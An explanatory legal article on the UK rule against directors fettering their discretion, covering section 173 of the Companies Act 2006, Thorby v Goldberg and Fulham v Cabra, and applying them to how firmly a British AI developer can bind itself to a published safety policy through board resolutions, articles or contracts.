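# How far directors of UK and Commonwealth companies can bind their future decisions, and what this means for AI safety policies

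## What is a fetter on directors' discretion, and who controls a British company?

A fetter on directors' discretion is a commitment that restricts how a company's directors may use a power later. Suppose a board promises a bank that the company will not sell its head office for ten years, and one of the directors promises a friend to vote for a merger next spring, whatever its terms. Under English law, the bank can generally hold the company to its promise, but the friend generally cannot hold the director to the vote, because the director had no right to promise it.

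The difference matters to anyone, typically a lender or landlord, who relies on what a company will do after its present directors have left. The public is in a similar position when an AI developer publishes a safety policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards required before it trains or releases a model. How firmly a British developer can bind itself to such a policy depends on who holds which powers inside the company.

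### The board and the members

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who run it and the people who own its shares. It owns property, makes contracts and owes debts in its own name, and it carries on when its directors or shareholders change. This allows it to make long-term promises. When a company takes a ten-year lease, for example, the company is the tenant, and the lease continues even if every director who approved it resigns.

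People still have to make the company's decisions. The *Companies Act 2006*, the UK's main company statute, leaves much of who decides what to each company's articles, the registered internal rules that bind the company and its members. *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008* contain a standard set for private companies limited by shares, which applies if a company registers none of its own. Under article 3 of that set, the directors manage the business and may use all the company's powers to do so. They decide by majority at a meeting, or unanimously without one. The quorum is two directors unless the board sets a higher number.

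Members are the persons entered in the company's register as belonging to it, usually its shareholders. They do not manage the business, but they can pass resolutions to change the directors who do and to change the company's rules, called its articles. At a meeting, an ordinary resolution needs more than half of the votes cast, and a special resolution needs at least 75%. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, each share carries one vote on a poll (a counted vote at a meeting), unless the articles provide otherwise. A private company can also pass most resolutions in writing, without a meeting. The percentage is then calculated from all the votes that eligible members hold, so not voting has the same effect as voting against the resolution, which is not the case at a meeting.

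The members can appoint a director by ordinary resolution, a power the model articles also give to the board. Under section 168 of the Act, the members can also remove a director by ordinary resolution at a meeting before the director's term ends, despite any agreement between the company and that director. They can amend the articles by special resolution under section 21, unless a provision for entrenchment makes a specified article harder to change. Under model article 4, they can also pass a special resolution directing the board to take or refrain from a specified action, but the resolution cannot undo what the directors have already done.

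### The seven general duties

Directors hold their powers for the company's benefit, and sections 171 to 177 of the Act place seven general duties on each of them:

- **Section 171:** follow the company's constitution (chiefly its articles) and use each power only for the purpose for which it exists.
- **Section 172:** promote the success of the company.
- **Section 173:** exercise independent judgment.
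- **Section 174:** use reasonable care, skill and diligence.
- **Section 175:** avoid conflicts between personal interests and the company's.
- **Section 176:** refuse benefits that third parties offer because of the directorship.
- **Section 177:** declare any interest in a transaction that the company proposes to make.

Directors owe these duties to the company, not to customers or the public, and individual members cannot ordinarily sue on them in their own right. In its explanatory notes, *General Duties of Directors* (2006), the government concluded from this that only the company can enforce the duties, though a member may sometimes bring a derivative claim on its behalf. The duties are also cumulative, so a director may not breach the articles even if they sincerely believe that doing so would make the company prosper.

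Section 172(1) requires a director to act in the way he honestly believes is "most likely to promote the success of the company", judged by what benefits all its members together. In doing so, he must have regard to long-term consequences, employees, relations with suppliers and customers, the community and the environment, a reputation for high standards of conduct, and fairness between members. The government's note on the section, *Duty to promote the success of the company* (2006), uses the common label "enlightened shareholder value" for this approach. The list does not name public safety, although harm from a dangerous AI model would bear on several of the items. Because the duty depends on the director's own honest view, two conscientious boards could read the same test results and reach opposite decisions about releasing a model.

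Section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* deals with fetters, and its wording matters for everything that follows. Subsection (1) is a single sentence: "A director of a company must exercise independent judgment." Subsection (2) then adds that "this duty is not infringed by his acting" in either of these ways:

- under paragraph (a), "in accordance with an agreement duly entered into by the company", where the agreement is one "that restricts the future exercise of discretion by its directors", or
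- under paragraph (b), "in a way authorised by the company's constitution".

Parliament has not amended that text since it came into force on 1 October 2007. The word "fetter" comes from older case law and does not appear in the text. The government's note on the section, *Duty to exercise independent judgment* (2006), uses the word to restate the duty as a ban on fettering future discretion, with two exceptions. According to the note, directors must also not subordinate their powers to the will of others, by delegation or otherwise, unless the company's constitution allows it.

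### Why fiduciaries may not promise in advance

Under section 170, the general duties replace certain common law rules and equitable principles, and judges must interpret the duties in the same way as the rules and principles they replaced. Equity is the body of law developed by the English Court of Chancery, in large part to control people who look after other people's property. Such people are fiduciaries, which means they hold powers for someone else's benefit and must use them loyally. Trustees are the standard example, and the rule against fettering is easiest to understand in their case.

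The rule is strict. *Prohibition on fettering of trustee decision making not absolute* (Burgess, 2024) quotes a summary of the rule from *Fitzwood v Unique Goal*, a 2001 Australian judgment later reversed on other grounds. If a trustee resolves in advance how to use a discretionary power, nobody can enforce the resolution. A court will not enforce a signed agreement to that effect either, though the trustee may have to pay damages for breaking it. The English textbook writers Underhill and Hayton call the rule "trite law", in a passage that a Queensland judge adopted in 2007 and that Professional Planner reproduces. In *Re Gibson's Settlement Trusts*, an English case reported in 1981, trustees had undertaken to execute a deed appointing trust money to the children of the man who set up the trust, and the undertaking was invalid because it fettered their discretion.

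The reason is that someone who gives trustees a choice, instead of fixed instructions, wants them to look at the facts when the time comes. A beneficiary who was comfortable when the trustees made their promise may be destitute when they share out the money. Trustees may still have provisional views. In a court decision that the law firm Ogier has summarised, the judge accepted that trustees can take account of their previous thinking, so long as they decide on the circumstances at the time of the decision. In *Owies v JJE Nominees*, a 2022 case that Burgess also quotes, the Court of Appeal of Victoria said that a trustee may not shed the responsibility of considering each case "by adopting a universal rule".

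That is uncomfortably close to a description of a policy. Boodle Hatfield's *Proprietary estoppel claim against trustees* describes an English dispute in which the trustees argued that the rule deprives "policies" of effect, along with covenants and undertakings. But in what appears to be the same case, Estates Gazette reported that the judge dismissed the trustees' applications to end the claim without a trial.

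The rule has limits even for trustees. Burgess describes *Irwin v Pamplin*, a 2024 case from New South Wales in which the trustee had known, before the trust existed, of an understanding about how it would share out the assets. The court held the trustee to that understanding for at least half of any income or capital it distributed, and the decision was upheld on appeal. The judges distinguished compelling a trustee to use a power in a particular way from preventing it from using the power in certain ways. A rule against releasing an untested model looks more like the latter, though a case about an Australian family trust is weak authority for a British technology company.

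Directors are fiduciaries too, and lawyers state the basic rule for them in much the same terms. Mondaq's *Appointing nominee directors and fettering of discretion of directors* covers the law of Jersey, where English cases carry weight. It starts from the rule that a director may not contract with fellow directors or outsiders to act in a certain way in future, but immediately adds that there are exceptions.

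The rule against fettering directors' discretion needs exceptions because a trading company has to make promises about the future. A lender wants to know that the company will not pledge the same assets to somebody else, and the owner of a data centre may build only if a customer commits to renting the capacity for years. Each of these contracts limits what later boards can do, and the other side agrees to the deal because of that limit. If directors could disown a contract whenever they came to think it a bad one, it would be worth no more than a statement of present intentions, and the company would struggle to borrow or buy on the terms its rivals get. Trustees also make contracts, but a family trust can mostly operate without promising anyone how it will use its discretions. English judges recognised the company's needs in cases such as *Fulham v Cabra*, and section 173(2)(a) now contains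 an exception for the company's agreements.

Nolan (2009), in *Controlling Fiduciary Power*, observes that any control over trustees and directors must limit the harm they can do without removing the discretion that makes their power useful. Controls that directors impose on themselves raise the same difficulty, because a commitment firm enough to stop the reckless release of an AI model could also stop a later board from replacing a safety test that no longer works.

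### A safety policy that rests on a board resolution

Suppose the directors of an AI developer adopt a safety policy by resolution and do nothing else. They have used their general power to manage the business, and next year's directors can use the same power to amend or repeal the policy. The company has made no agreement that restricts them, so the exception in section 173(2)(a) does not apply. The articles do not mention the policy, so section 173(2)(b) does not apply either.

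Declaring the policy irrevocable would add very little, because later directors must exercise their own judgment and an earlier board's resolution does not excuse them from doing so. Handing the release decision to a safety committee would not bind them either, since model article 5 allows the board to revoke any delegation or alter its terms. Under section 172, a director who honestly concludes that the policy is damaging the company's success has a duty to act on that conclusion, which may mean supporting repeal. The same section requires a director who thinks the company's reputation depends on the policy to defend it.

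The policy still has some value. Staff will follow it until the board changes it, and dropping it in public may be embarrassing. But a board under enough commercial pressure can decide to accept the embarrassment.

### The example company

We will apply each legal device to the same imaginary company, a British AI developer that is a private company limited by shares. It uses the model articles, except where a device under discussion changes them. Its founders hold 40% of the votes, venture investors 45%, a staff trust 14% and an independent safety trustee 1%. Its safety policy forbids the release of any model above a stated capability threshold (a measured level of ability at, say, breaking into computer systems) until an outside evaluator has reported. The policy requires only a report, so even a damning one would satisfy it.

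If every member votes, and each group votes as a block, the thresholds work out like this:

| Voting in favour, with everyone else against | Share of votes | Ordinary resolution | Special resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and investors | 85% | Passes | Passes |
| Investors and staff trust | 59% | Passes | Fails |
| Founders and staff trust | 54% | Passes | Fails |
| Investors and safety trustee | 46% | Fails | Fails |
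| Founders and safety trustee | 41% | Fails | Fails |

The safety trustee's 1% never changes a result on these figures. The founders and the investors can each block a special resolution alone, but the staff trust and the safety trustee cannot block one even together. If the founders stay away from a meeting, the investors hold 45 of the remaining 60 votes, which is exactly 75%, and can rewrite the articles by themselves, which they could not do by written resolution.

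The policy can therefore be undone in several ways. A majority of directors at a properly called meeting can repeal it, and with a quorum of two that could mean two people. If the board keeps the policy, any two of the three larger groups can vote its members out and appoint others. Founders and investors acting together can also direct the existing board, by special resolution, to release the model.

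When founders and investors disagree, the staff trust decides who sits on the board. The trustees legally hold its votes, because under model article 23 the company deals only with the registered holder of a share. Like the directors, the trustees are fiduciaries, and they may be no freer than the directors to promise in advance how they will vote unless their trust deed allows it.

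## What did the courts decide in Thorby v Goldberg and Fulham v Cabra?

In Thorby v Goldberg (1964), the High Court of Australia allowed directors to make some promises about a board's future decisions. It based this on when directors exercise their discretion. The English Court of Appeal adopted the same reasoning in Fulham v Cabra (1992), a dispute over a football ground.

### Thorby v Goldberg

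In *Thorby v Goldberg*, all the members of a company made an agreement as a group, and the board had to take certain steps to carry it out. When the other side sued on the agreement, the defendants argued that it had never bound anyone, first because its terms were too uncertain. Justice Kitto answered that a contract can leave one side some choice about how to perform it and still be a contract.

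The defendants also argued that the agreement was illegal, because an agreement that settles in advance how directors will use their fiduciary powers is contrary to the policy of the law and void. This argument applies the rule for trustees to directors.

Kitto J replied that the argument was wrong about when directors make their decision. The 1992 judgment, which appears in full in Estates Gazette's *Fulham Football Club Ltd and others v Cabra Estates plc*, quotes him at length. For many transactions, he said, "the proper time for the exercise of the directors' discretion" is when they negotiate the contract, not when the company has to perform it. He gave the sale of land as a familiar example. A board that sells a field considers the price, the buyer and the company's need for the field before it signs. On the day of the transfer it has nothing left to decide, and it cannot keep the field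 even if prices have risen.

Directors may therefore bind themselves to do whatever a contract requires of the board if, when they make it, they honestly believe that the company should enter into it and carry it out. McTiernan and Windeyer JJ agreed with Kitto J. Owen J agreed with him on this point, reasoning that directors who had properly considered the agreement before signing had already exercised their discretion and so had not fettered it.

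The decision is limited because the judges were ruling on a written defence, without evidence of what the directors had thought. Owen J said only that, for all the defence showed, the directors might have considered the matter properly, and that the defendants had not alleged otherwise. That suggests anyone attacking such a promise must at least allege that the directors failed to consider it properly.

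The other limit is that all the shareholders had joined in the agreement. Kitto J mentioned this when he stated his rule, and Menzies J relied on it, reasoning that the directors had promised only what all the shareholders had committed themselves to bring about. English judges would have to decide how much that mattered. They were also free to reject the whole approach, because Australian decisions, like the Canadian cases on directors' promises, do not bind them.

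### Fulham changes sides, twice

Fulham Football Club played at Craven Cottage, in west London. Vicenza, a subsidiary of the property company Cabra Estates, owned the ground, and the company that ran the club leased it through a subsidiary. In February 1989 Vicenza applied for permission to build housing over the whole site, which would have forced the club to share another team's ground. The local council preferred a smaller development that kept the football pitch. In May it made a compulsory purchase order, which would have forced Vicenza to sell if the government confirmed it. A public inquiry into both schemes was due to open on 30 January 1990. Fulham's directors supported the council until about three days before that date.

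On 28 January they changed sides. An agreement signed that day entitled Fulham's company to £2m at once, and another £9m or more if Vicenza got vacant possession of the ground and planning permission. The company could also regain the name Fulham Football Club Ltd, which Vicenza was then using.

In a separate letter to Cabra, the four directors and a company that held shares in Fulham promised to use their "powers and rights as directors and members" to make Fulham stop supporting compulsory purchase and to keep it from objecting to any application to redevelop Craven Cottage. They also promised that Fulham would, if asked, write to the planning authorities in favour of Vicenza's applications. These promises were to last seven years or until a major development received planning permission, whichever came first.

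The parties had split the deal into two documents for tax reasons, and the Court of Appeal read them together as parts of one transaction. Fulham's company did not sign one of them, the letter. On its own, the letter would have been private promises to an outsider about how to run the company, with no benefit to the company.

The directors kept their promise at the first inquiry, which closed on 22 February 1990. In November the Secretary of State refused both schemes. Vicenza applied again, the council refused again, and a second inquiry opened on 2 June 1992.

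By then the directors had changed their minds. On 5 June their solicitors wrote to Cabra's side that the directors had given the undertakings in the expectation of financial security for Fulham, and that Cabra's current financial position had undermined that expectation. Nobody was trying to buy the ground compulsorily any longer, either. The solicitors claimed that the directors' duty to act in Fulham's best interests qualified the undertakings. Cabra's solicitors rejected this on 8 June. The same day, Fulham's side sued for a declaration that the directors could give the inquiry any relevant evidence they thought was in Fulham's best interests.

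### Chadwick J's ruling and the appeal

Chadwick J ruled for Fulham on 19 June, on two grounds. He read the promise not to object as applying only to the original compulsory purchase order and any substitute for it, so it did not cover the 1992 inquiry. He also held that public policy forbids enforcing a promise that might deter a witness from giving truthful evidence to an inquiry. But he rejected the argument from directors' duties, because the people who had made the promise were the company's only members, and he thought that directors do not improperly fetter their discretion by giving an undertaking that every member approves.

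The Independent's *Law Report* (1992) dates the appeal decision to 31 July 1992, less than eight weeks after the directors sued. Lord Justice Neill gave the judgment of the court, sitting with Lords Justices Balcombe and Steyn. They reversed Chadwick J, rejecting both of his reasons. They held that the promise covered any application to redevelop the ground during the seven years.

On public policy, the judges accepted that nobody can lawfully promise to give false evidence, and that no contract can stop a witness from obeying a subpoena (a court order to attend). But they held that a party to a land deal may promise to support the other side's planning applications. Solicitors in the City of London and elsewhere had told the court that developers regarded such promises as necessary protection. The judges also gave weight to the public interest in "holding commercial men to their bargains".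 They saw no objection if Fulham's letter of support included a sentence explaining that the undertaking required the letter.

On directors' duties, the court adopted the rule in *Thorby v Goldberg*. Directors must act in good faith in the company's interests, but this duty does not always stop them from contracting about how they will use their powers in future. A complete ban could keep companies out of deals that would benefit them. The undertakings were part of arrangements that brought Fulham substantial benefits, so the directors had not improperly fettered their discretion.

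The directors had also asked the court to imply a term that the letter would never require them to act inconsistently with their duties to the company. The court refused. Such a term would have made each promise binding only as long as the board still thought it a good one.

The judgment did not settle what relief Cabra would get, and the judges invited further argument on that question. Their discussion of public policy also shows that a promise can be valid even if a court would not order anyone to perform it. They said that someone who objects to a private bill in Parliament may validly agree to withdraw the objection for money, but a court will probably refuse to order them to keep the agreement and will leave the matter to Parliament.

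### Why the members' consent was not the reason

Chadwick J and the Court of Appeal agreed that the directors' duties did not release them, but gave different reasons. Chadwick J followed Menzies J in relying on the consent of all the members. This reasoning is appealing because, if every member has agreed, there seems to be nobody left to complain.

The Court of Appeal found "some difficulty" with it. Directors owe their duties to the company, which the judges said "is more than just the sum total of its members". Present and potential creditors also have an interest in what happens to the company, and section 309 of the Companies Act 1985 at that time required directors to have regard to the interests of employees.

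A board that satisfies the Thorby rule can bind the company without asking its members. The directors of the example company could sign a long contract even if the investors, who hold 45% of the votes, disliked it. Conversely, a unanimous vote of the members does not by itself show that the directors considered the company's interests.

The law on both groups has since changed. Employees' interests are now one item in the section 172 list. The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) record a suggestion that directors may have to consider creditors' interests as a company nears insolvency, a question the Act left to the courts. The UK Supreme Court recognised such a duty in *BTI v Sequana* in 2022. A young AI developer may spend heavily for years before it earns much, so when it signs a safety promise could matter. Directors who sign just after the company receives a large investment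 can think mainly about its long-term success, but if the money has almost run out, they must also consider how the promise would affect its creditors.

### Promises to win the shareholders' approval

Two English decisions seemed to help Fulham. In *Rackham v Peek Foods* and *John Crowther Group v Carpets International*, directors had promised to use their best endeavours to get their shareholders to approve a deal. The deal in *Rackham* was the purchase of a property company, and the property market fell before the shareholders voted. The deal in *Crowther* was a sale, and a rival buyer then offered more. Both boards stopped supporting the original deal, and both judges held that the other side could not enforce the promise.

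The Court of Appeal dealt with these cases in one short paragraph, noting that nobody had cited Thorby in either of them. It said the decisions might be right on their particular facts, but were wrong if they meant that directors can never bind themselves as to the future use of their powers. The court did not say which facts might justify the decisions.

One possible distinction is that all of Fulham's members had signed the undertaking, while the shareholders in the other two cases had not yet voted. But the Court of Appeal is very unlikely to have meant this, because it had just declined to rely on the members' consent.

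Asking about timing, as Kitto J did, gives a better answer. A board that sells a field makes the whole decision when it signs the contract. But when a contract depends on the shareholders' approval, it leaves them a second decision, and they need advice that is honest on the day they vote. The directors therefore still have to advise them, even if they have finished deciding whether they want the deal themselves. If the promises in Rackham and Crowther had bound the directors regardless, they would have had to recommend a deal they now thought bad to shareholders who were relying on their opinion. Fulham's letter to the planning authorities need not have misled anyone in that way, because Fulham could state openly that it was writing under a contract.

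*Dawson International v Coats Patons*, a Scottish takeover case, fits this distinction fairly well. Dawson claimed that the Coats board had agreed to recommend its bid and not to co-operate with a rival bidder, and then did the opposite. In 1988 Lord Cullen refused to dismiss the claim, rejecting the argument that directors' duties made any such agreement impossible, though he accepted that directors who advise shareholders must not mislead them. A later judge heard the evidence and found that the two companies had never made a binding contract, so the case supports the distinction only modestly. It does suggest that a board can agree not to help a rival bidder but must still advise shareholders honestly.

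A promise to recommend something may be enforceable in some settings. Trans-Lex's *Northern Counties Securities, Ltd v Jackson & Steeple, Ltd* (1974) summarises an English case about a company that needed its shareholders' approval to issue shares to the claimants. The directors had to recommend a vote in favour, but this obligation came from a court order. The shareholders owed the company no fiduciary duty, could vote as they pleased, and would not have been in contempt of court for rejecting the resolution.

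Suppose a government department agrees to buy services from the example company, and in return the directors promise that the members will write the safety policy into the articles. That takes a special resolution, which either the founders or the investors can block on their own. The directors can safely promise to call a meeting and propose the resolution. If they promise to recommend it whatever happens in the meantime, they risk the same result as in Rackham and Crowther. Their promises also don't oblige any member to vote for the resolution, so the department would do better to get the founders and the investors to sign as well.

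### The test, step by step

A court that applied the two appeal decisions to a directors' promise could work through it in this order:

1. Find the contract. The promise must belong to a bargain made for the company, as the Fulham letter did even though the company had not signed it. A policy on a website is not enough unless it forms part of a contract.
2. Go back to the date of the contract, and ask what the directors thought of it then.
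3. Ask whether they honestly believed that the company as a whole would be better off both entering into the deal and carrying it out.
4. Check that the promise asks no more of the board than the deal needs. The rule covers whatever is "necessary to effectuate" the contract, which would not obviously include an unrelated promise added to it.
5. Apply the ordinary law of contract. One clause of the Fulham letter required the company to make an "equal and opposite response" if a director or employee broke ranks, and Cabra's own counsel accepted that it was too vague to enforce.

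If the promise passes the test, a later change of mind is no defence, even if it is sincere. Parliament has since used different wording to deal with company agreements, in section 173(2) of the *Companies Act 2006*.

It is unclear whether the company must also actually benefit. Kitto J asked only what the directors believed. The Court of Appeal endorsed his rule, but it also spoke of contracts "manifestly for the benefit of the company" and pointed to the substantial benefits Fulham received. Perhaps it mentioned the benefits only as good evidence of honest belief. The distinction rarely matters in an ordinary commercial deal, because the company gets money or property in return. But it could decide a case about a safety promise that delays a profitable model and brings no measurable benefit, so a developer would be wise to get a real payment or some other clear advantage in exchange.

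### Is honest belief at signing enough?

An obvious criticism of this test is that it prevents few agreements. Directors can honestly believe in a foolish agreement, and an outsider will struggle to prove what they believed several years ago. The test also excludes events after signing, which trustees must consider. Fulham's directors signed to gain financial security and later doubted that Cabra could provide it, but this did not release them.

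In Fulham v Cabra, the directors who wanted to escape the undertaking were the ones who had signed it. It is easier to say that they had already exercised their discretion than to say it of a successor, who would not have seen the negotiations or been a party to the letter. A promise made by the company itself avoids this problem, since the company remains bound when its directors change.

Honest belief has never been the only control on directors. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Company Directors* (1998) listed proper purpose separately from the rule against fetters in its classification of directors' fiduciary duties, and a board can satisfy one while breaking the other. In *Mills v Mills*, an Australian case of 1938, Dixon J looked for the substantial object that really motivated the board and asked whether the power existed for that object. In *Ex parte Glossop; Re a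 Company (No 00370 or 1987)*, a 1988 dispute about unpaid dividends, Harman J said that a board cannot justify its actions by "invoking the incantation" that it decided in good faith in the company's interests. A court can set a decision aside even if the directors had no corrupt motive and honestly thought it best for the company.

The courts have applied this kind of control to a long-term contract. Maitland Chambers' *Lee Panavision Ltd v Lee Lighting Ltd* describes a 1991 case in which one company managed another and had nominees on its board. The manager knew that the shareholders intended to end the arrangement and remove the nominees. Before they could, the nominees committed the managed company to a new management agreement. The manager sought an injunction to keep the agreement in force, but lost at first instance and on appeal because directors may not use their powers to keep themselves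 or their friends in control. If the example company's directors signed a seven-year safety contract in the week before the investors removed them, the investors' lawyers would probably rely on this case. The directors would have to show that they were trying to make the models safer, not to restrict their successors.

It is uncertain where that line falls. In *Criterion Properties v Stratford*, a company had agreed to buy out its business partner on very generous terms if somebody took over the company or certain executives left. In 2004 the House of Lords sent the dispute to trial without deciding whether directors could ever properly sign such an agreement.

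The reply addresses disloyal promises well, but honest mistakes much less so. If a board agrees to use a test because it sincerely wants safer models, it has acted in good faith and for a proper purpose, even if the test soon becomes useless. The directors might have to compensate the company if they were careless, but the company would ordinarily still be bound by its contract.

Still, it is hard to see how judges could tighten the test without undermining the binding contracts it protects. If courts could reconsider whether a promise still made sense, boards that regretted a contract would ask them to. The parties can deal with much of the problem in the contract. Fulham's undertaking had an end date, for instance, but its directors did not secure a right to withdraw if Cabra got into financial trouble.

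## Would a contractual promise about AI safety satisfy section 173?

A contract can satisfy section 173 even if it stops later directors from releasing a model when they want to. The company itself must properly enter into the agreement, and its directors must honestly believe at the time that it is good for the company. A published safety policy usually falls outside the exception for company agreements, because it is not an agreement with anybody. It is less clear whether directors who keep a valid promise also comply with sections 172 and 174 once keeping it starts to harm the company.

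### Where the wording came from

The process began when the Scottish Law Commission (1998), in a joint consultation paper with its English counterpart, published a draft statement of directors' duties. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission also attached a draft to their final report of September 1999. That draft's paragraph on independence says a director must not agree to restrict his own judgment, with one exception. If he believes in good faith that the company should enter into a transaction and carry it out, he may restrict himself "by agreeing to act in a particular way to achieve this". This is very nearly the rule in *Thorby v Goldberg*.

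The Company Law Review, set up by the government in 1998, then recommended a statutory statement codifying the existing law with two exceptions. According to the government's notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, both exceptions concern conflicts of interest, so Parliament did not mean to change the rule against fetters. The Bill reached the House of Lords in November 2005. Mondaq's *Directors and Officers Liability Review Spring 2006* (2006) quotes its clause 157, which already had the wording of today's section 173.

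Between 1999 and 2005 the emphasis moved from the director to the company. The 1999 draft concerned what a director agrees to and believes, whereas the Act refers to "an agreement duly entered into by the company" and does not mention belief. The Fulham directors' letter to Cabra would have fitted the draft more easily than it fits the Act.

Section 170(4) closes much of that gap, because judges must still interpret the duties in line with the rules they replaced. A judge therefore starts with the words of section 173 and uses *Fulham v Cabra* to interpret them. Roach (2025) still lists *Fulham* under section 173 in *Company Law*, a list of leading cases for students. *Directors' duty to exercise independent judgment* (2017), an article in the journal *Company Lawyer*, includes *Thorby* in its account of how the section came about.

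However, when the Bill appeared, the law firm CMS warned that older cases would probably carry less authority where they stated a duty differently from the statute, especially if the two were inconsistent. The *Thorby* test of honest belief at signing should survive, since nothing in section 173 contradicts it. But a court may be less willing than the judges in *Fulham* to accept a promise that the company did not sign.

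### Section 173(2)(a), phrase by phrase

"An agreement" needs at least two sides. A board resolution is not one, however solemn its wording.

"Duly entered into" must at least mean that the people who made the agreement had authority and followed the articles. The example company would need either a board meeting with a quorum or a unanimous decision without a meeting. The phrase may also cover the directors' state of mind. CMS summarised the clause as allowing an agreement that the directors considered to be in the company's best interests when they made it, which is the same test as in *Thorby*.

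A contract can bind a company even if it was not duly entered into, because company law protects outsiders who deal with the company in good faith. Suppose an outgoing board breaches the articles by signing a safety contract with a customer who suspects nothing. The company may have to perform the contract or pay damages, even though section 173(2)(a) does not protect the new directors. They would then have to decide for themselves which was better for the company, and could properly choose to perform.

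Section 173(2)(a) protects directors who act under an agreement entered into "by the company", and the directors' letter in *Fulham* does not clearly meet that requirement. The club's company had not signed the letter, and the promises counted as part of its bargain only because the Court of Appeal read the letter with the main agreement. A court could treat such a letter the same way today. Without a linked agreement, the directors would have only a private promise and would have to argue that section 173(1) itself allows it because they used their judgment when they signed. An AI developer can avoid this argument by having the company sign.

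The agreement must be one "that restricts the future exercise of discretion by its directors". Read literally, this covers almost any long-term contract, even one that doesn't mention the board. It is harder to say how much discretion an agreement can remove before it is more than a restriction, but the limit probably comes from the rule, restated in the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, against subordinating the board's powers to somebody else. A promise to wait for an evaluator's report leaves the release decision with the board. A court would probably also treat an evaluator's veto over the company's most capable models as a restriction, because the board would still run the rest of the business. A contract that let an outsider decide every release, price and budget looks more like a surrender of the board's powers.

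Finally, the director has to act "in accordance with" the agreement. If the directors still hold the model back after the evaluator has reported, they may have good reasons, but they cannot rely on the contract to justify doing so.

### Is a director safe once the promise has become harmful?

Suppose the example company has promised a customer not to release a certain model until a named evaluator has reported. The evaluator turns out to have a year's backlog. Waiting will cost the company £10m in sales, while breaking the promise would cost £2m in damages. A director votes to wait because the company gave its word. She has not breached section 173, but the company might still claim that she breached section 172 by failing to promote its success.

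The wording of the *Companies Act 2006* favours a narrow reading, on which the exception in section 173(2) protects a director only from breach of section 173. The exception begins "This duty is not infringed", in the singular, and under section 179 more than one of the general duties may apply to the same conduct. By contrast, section 180(4)(b) protects directors who follow provisions in the articles on conflicts of interest from breach of "the general duties" as a group, so Parliament evidently knew how to write a wider exception. On the narrow reading, directors must still ask whether performing the contract is best for the company, and the contract is only one of the facts they consider.

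On a wider reading, a director who performs a valid agreement does not breach section 172 either. Section 172 derives from the duty to act in the company's best interests, which did not release Fulham's directors from their agreement. If section 170(4) requires judges to interpret section 172 in the same way as that older duty, the director made the relevant decision when the company signed and does not make it again each time performance falls due. The exception in section 173 would also be of little use if every act it permitted breached section 172.

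*Fulham* does not quite settle the point, though. The court decided that Cabra could rely on the promise, but not whether a company could sue its own directors for keeping a promise that would have been cheaper to break. The choice between the two readings doesn't affect the customer, who has a contract with the company either way.

The narrow reading fits the text better, but the two readings differ less in practice than they seem to. Section 172 depends on what the director honestly thinks, and the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* leave it to directors, not courts, to judge what counts as success. If she thinks that a reputation for keeping safety promises is worth more than the £8m difference, she satisfies section 172 on either reading. She needs the wider reading only if she privately believes that the company should break its promise but keeps it anyway. Even then, the company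 would have to make the unattractive argument that she should have made it break a lawful contract. Members can also reduce the risk, because section 180(4)(a) preserves the rules under which a company may authorise what would otherwise be a breach of duty.

Directors still owe a duty of care under section 174, and nothing in the agreement excuses carelessness. Before signing, they should have asked how busy the evaluator was. Afterwards, they have to watch for exit dates and ask for a waiver if they need one. Each director is held to the standard of a reasonably diligent person doing the same job who also has any extra knowledge that director has. A director who trained as a machine learning researcher should therefore notice sooner than one who trained as an accountant that a safety test has stopped working.

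### Advice, committees and nominees

RPC's *Oscars 2026*, a law firm's guide to the duty of independent judgment, explains that directors may rely on advice if they decide for themselves whether to follow it. The example company's directors can give great weight to an evaluator's report, but they should read it and be able to say why they agreed with it.

Directors can also delegate, but according to *Directors duties statutory regime* (2025), the company's constitution should authorise any delegation to a committee or a single director. The model articles do this, though they also let the board revoke the delegation. If the company had promised a customer to keep a safety committee in place for three years, the board could still abolish the committee under the articles, but the company would be in breach of contract.

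Nominee directors, chosen by a particular shareholder or lender, owe the same duties as their colleagues. In *Kuwait Asia Bank v National Mutual Life Nominees*, an appeal from New Zealand, the Privy Council held that a bank's nominees had to ignore the bank's wishes when they acted for the company. A nominee therefore cannot vote for or against releasing a model simply because the investor or safety trustee who nominated them says so. Similarly, if the example company had a foreign parent, its directors could not adopt the parent's safety policy merely because it suited the group.

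*Stobart v Tinkler*, a 2019 High Court case, concerns a director who went too far in acting independently of his board. Andrew Tinkler had stepped down as chief executive of Stobart, an infrastructure group, but remained a director. He privately criticised the chairman to major shareholders, and later wrote to shareholders and employees about his quarrel with the board. According to McGuireWoods' *Breach of Fiduciary Duties by a Dissenting Director* (2019), he won the support of a simple majority of shareholders. The board removed him the day after the shareholders re-elected him, and Judge Russen QC held that the removal was lawful and that Tinkler had breached his duties. Tinkler later claimed that Stobart had obtained the judgment by fraud, but the High Court dismissed that claim, according to Rosenblatt.

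According to Clarkslegal's *Importance of good corporate governance*, the judge thought a dissenting director should raise the matter with the board and, if it is serious enough, at a general meeting. He also thought the director should speak to shareholders only with the board present or with its permission, and to all of them where possible. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2019) points out that Stobart was a Guernsey company, so the case is persuasive on section 173 rather than a direct ruling on it.

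A safety-minded director who believes that the example company is about to release a model in breach of its promise can argue and vote against the release, but she takes a risk if she privately lobbies the staff trust to remove the chairman. The contract can make her position easier by requiring the company to send every evaluator's report to the other party, so that the information is shared with the company's agreement.

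### A published policy

If a company publishes its safety policy on its website and signs nothing, it has probably not made a contract. English law normally enforces a promise only if someone gave something in return, known as consideration. People who read the policy have given nothing, and the company probably did not intend to make a contract with them.

A public statement can occasionally become a contract. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), a manufacturer advertised £100 for anyone who used its product as directed and still caught influenza, and the Court of Appeal made it pay. The advertisement asked readers to do something specific. An AI developer could make a similar offer by promising to delay a release if an outside researcher reports a specified kind of flaw before a set date. A researcher who reported such a flaw in time could fairly argue that there was a contract.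 Few statements in a safety policy are that specific. A commitment to "appropriate safeguards" would probably be too vague to enforce even if somebody had paid for it.

Without an agreement, section 173(2)(a) does not apply to an AI safety policy, and the promise lasts only as long as the board wants it to. This is so even though the policy may well benefit the company by attracting staff and customers, and the directors may sincerely intend to keep it for years. A customer contract that incorporates the policy "as amended from time to time" is scarcely better, since the company can amend the policy, so the customer should attach a dated copy instead.

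### A clause in a contract

A contract with a customer, investor or public body solves the problem of consideration if it includes the clause from the start. The customer pays fees, the investor pays for shares, and a public body might provide money or computing power. If a customer asks for the clause six months later and offers nothing new, the company may be able to argue that it received nothing in return for the promise.

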